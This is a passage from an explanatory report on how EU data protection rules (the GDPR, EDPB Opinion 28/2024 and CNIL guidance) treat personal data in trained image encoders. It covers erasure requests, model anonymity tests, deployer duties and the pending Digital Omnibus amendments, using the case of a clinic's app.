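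The CNIL holds that people have rights over a model as well as its training data, unless the model is anonymous. A clinic or company that deletes a file from the training data may therefore still have obligations concerning the model.

### When a model contains personal data

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous if there is only an "insignificant" chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set, whether by extracting the data from the model directly or by querying it. A model does not pass merely because it consists only of weights. Authorities have to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account what an attack would cost and what else the attacker might already know.

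This standard differs from those in unlearning research. Full deletion requires a model like one that never trained on the photograph, even if nobody could learn anything about the patient from the original model. The EDPB's test depends on what somebody could find out, so an encoder could pass while still carrying the photograph's influence. A clinic could also unlearn the photograph exactly from its head and still run a system that fails, because the encoder reveals personal data.

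Membership can matter under this test because the EDPB mentions membership inference as something an attacker might achieve in realistic conditions and as an attack developers should test for. Abascal and colleagues' successful attack on small encoders would therefore count against a claim that a similar encoder, trained on pictures of identifiable people, is anonymous. There is no comparable evidence either way for CLIP or DINOv3.

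A developer couldn't rely only on an average attack score close to guessing, because the chance of exposing personal data has to be insignificant "for any data subject". An encoder might expose one unusual photograph while hiding thousands of ordinary ones. The EDPB adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. It gives particular weight to techniques such as differential privacy but sets no value of ε.

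Authorities may also expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. DINOv3 may therefore face a stricter assessment than an encoder kept on its developer's servers.

The EDPB is also revising its general guidance on anonymity. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the July 2026 draft follows a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice in treating anonymity as relative, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. If authorities applied this to weights, φ might be personal data for the company, which has the pretraining images and can run strong attacks, but anonymous for the clinic. This extension to weights is an inference, and the draft is not final. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October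 2026 as the end of the public consultation.

### If the company had no right to use the pictures

The company's pretraining may have been unlawful from the start. The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, including health data, unless an exception applies. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that if an organisation collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The exception for data that people have clearly chosen to make public themselves would not cover Lapine's surgical photographs, which reached the web without her consent. However, the EDPB only restates these rules and does not work out what they mean for a web-scale training set.

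Opinion 28/2024 discusses what happens after a company trains a model without a valid legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

| Who uses the model afterwards | Does it still contain personal data? | How the unlawful training affects that use |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained it | Yes | Authorities decide case by case whether the later use is unlawful too |
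| Another controller, such as the clinic | Yes | Authorities decide case by case, and consider whether the clinic checked how the company had developed the model |
| Either of them | No, the company made it anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training should not affect it |

Somebody has to demonstrate the anonymity in the last row, because the EDPB does not accept assertion alone. The GDPR would still apply to new photographs that patients upload to the app.

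The middle row applies to the clinic if φ is not anonymous. The EDPB expects such a deployer to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. It should check where the data came from, including whether any came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk that the deployed model poses to the people in the training data. An app that returns one of two labels probably poses little risk. For some AI systems, EU law requires the provider to sign a declaration that includes compliance with data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take this declaration into account but need not treat it as conclusive.

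A clinic using CLIP could search for rulings against OpenAI, but it couldn't examine the training images, which OpenAI hasn't released. The EDPB doesn't explain what a deployer should do when the developer won't disclose its sources. If the clinic used an OpenCLIP encoder instead, it could look through the LAION data, and might find material it wouldn't want its app's encoder to have been trained on.

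### What a request to the company could achieve

Someone in Lapine's position would have to help the company find her picture. The CNIL does not require developers to keep identifying details just to answer requests, but people can supply information to search with, such as the image itself. In one of the CNIL's examples, a developer that scraped the web indexes the URLs it collected from and asks people for the URL of the page concerned.

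Removing the picture from the dataset is then fairly simple. For a model that is not anonymous, the CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, and accepts that a developer may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. The developer normally has one month to respond, which can be extended by two more. After retraining, the developer should supply the new version to its users, if necessary under a contract that requires them to keep up to date, and encourage anyone who holds an older version to delete it. Such a contract would be hard to enforce against everyone who has downloaded an encoder.

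A developer can sometimes refuse an erasure request because of the cost of complying. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that draws on many public sources. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another example, an insurance model reveals the settlement of a person's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the burden on the developer. On this reasoning, a request to retrain the largest DINOv3 network to remove one ordinary holiday picture would probably fail. The CNIL warns, though, that if unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

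Where retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filtering a system's outputs. This makes sense for a chatbot that repeats somebody's address, but the clinic's app returns only a label, so a filter would have nothing to remove. Filtering would also leave φ unchanged. The CNIL also notes that a list of people to filter out can make membership attacks easier.

However the controller responds, the CNIL recommends that it tell people whether it has applied their request to the training data or to the model. A company that deletes Lapine's photographs from P but keeps using the old encoder should tell her both facts.

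### A withdrawn dataset and the encoders trained on it

LAION-5B was withdrawn over links to child sexual abuse material, but encoders trained on it stayed in use. For instance, Miyamoto and colleagues' 2025 test model contains an OpenCLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B, the part of the collection with English captions. An encoder trained on people's pictures was therefore put to a new use after the dataset containing those pictures had been withdrawn.

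A data protection authority has wider powers than a dataset's creators. The EDPB states that after finding an infringement, an authority may order a controller to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, it may order the controller to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem instead. National law may add to this. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids using data processed in breach of the rules.

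An order against the company would not automatically remove copies of φ from other people's computers. When a controller erases personal data, Article 19 requires it to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB suggests that a developer may have to notify deployers, but doesn't specify what the clinic must do when it receives the notice.

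### Does the clinic's duty reach the encoder?

Neither the GDPR nor this guidance settles how far the clinic must go once it has removed the photograph from T and refitted the head. There is a reasonable argument that it can stop there. Each controller has to justify the processing it carries out, and the clinic never chose, collected or held the images in P, nor can it look up whether the photograph is among them. The CNIL accepts that an organisation may refuse a request if it is not the controller in question or can show that it cannot identify the person in the data. On this view, a patient worried about the encoder should write to the company.

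The opposing argument rests on the clinic's use of φ. The EDPB describes an organisation that acquires a non-anonymous model as one that "processes the personal data by itself". If φ contains personal data, the clinic processes that data whenever it runs the app, no matter who trained φ, and Article 17 gives people a right to erasure against any controller. The CNIL also expects a model's provider to give deployers the means to meet their own obligations. The clinic couldn't retrain φ, but it could forward the request, install a corrected version if the company released one, or switch to another encoder.

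If φ is anonymous in the clinic's hands, the first argument holds, because the clinic has no personal data in φ to erase. If it isn't, the second argument seems the better reading of Opinion 28/2024, because the EDPB would hardly ask deployers to investigate a model's origins if they had no responsibility for what was in it. But that investigation concerns whether the company trained φ lawfully, and the EDPB does not go on to say that a deployer must act on one patient's request. The cost of replacing an encoder would also weigh against requiring the clinic to do so for a single photograph.

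In January 2026 the CNIL promised a separate document on how providers and deployers of non-anonymous models should divide their responsibilities. It is also working with other French bodies on software to assess whether a model processes personal data.

### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. The amendments are not yet law because the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which should settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The package's changes to the AI Act, however, have been in force since July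 2026.

The Council's text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, allowing organisations to rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or run AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that a Council draft opposed such an article as recently as April. Cornelißen writes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that developers would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned. But the privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would in effect presume that the company's interest prevails.

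The wording of the right to object may matter more for erasure. According to EAIF (2026), an industry group, the Commission's version includes a right to object that a developer could not override. The Council refers instead to the existing right, which a developer can override if it has compelling legitimate grounds. Since a successful objection is a ground for erasure, the Commission's version would have made it easier for people to get their pictures out of P. Neither version would guarantee that the company retrained φ.

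The Council's text also covers sensitive data included in a training set by accident. As Cornelißen explains, a company that finds such data would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and prevent third parties from getting it. A company that offers only a finished app might manage this for a photograph like Lapine's, but one that has published its encoder might not, because if the weights contain the photograph in the legal sense, every download passes it on.
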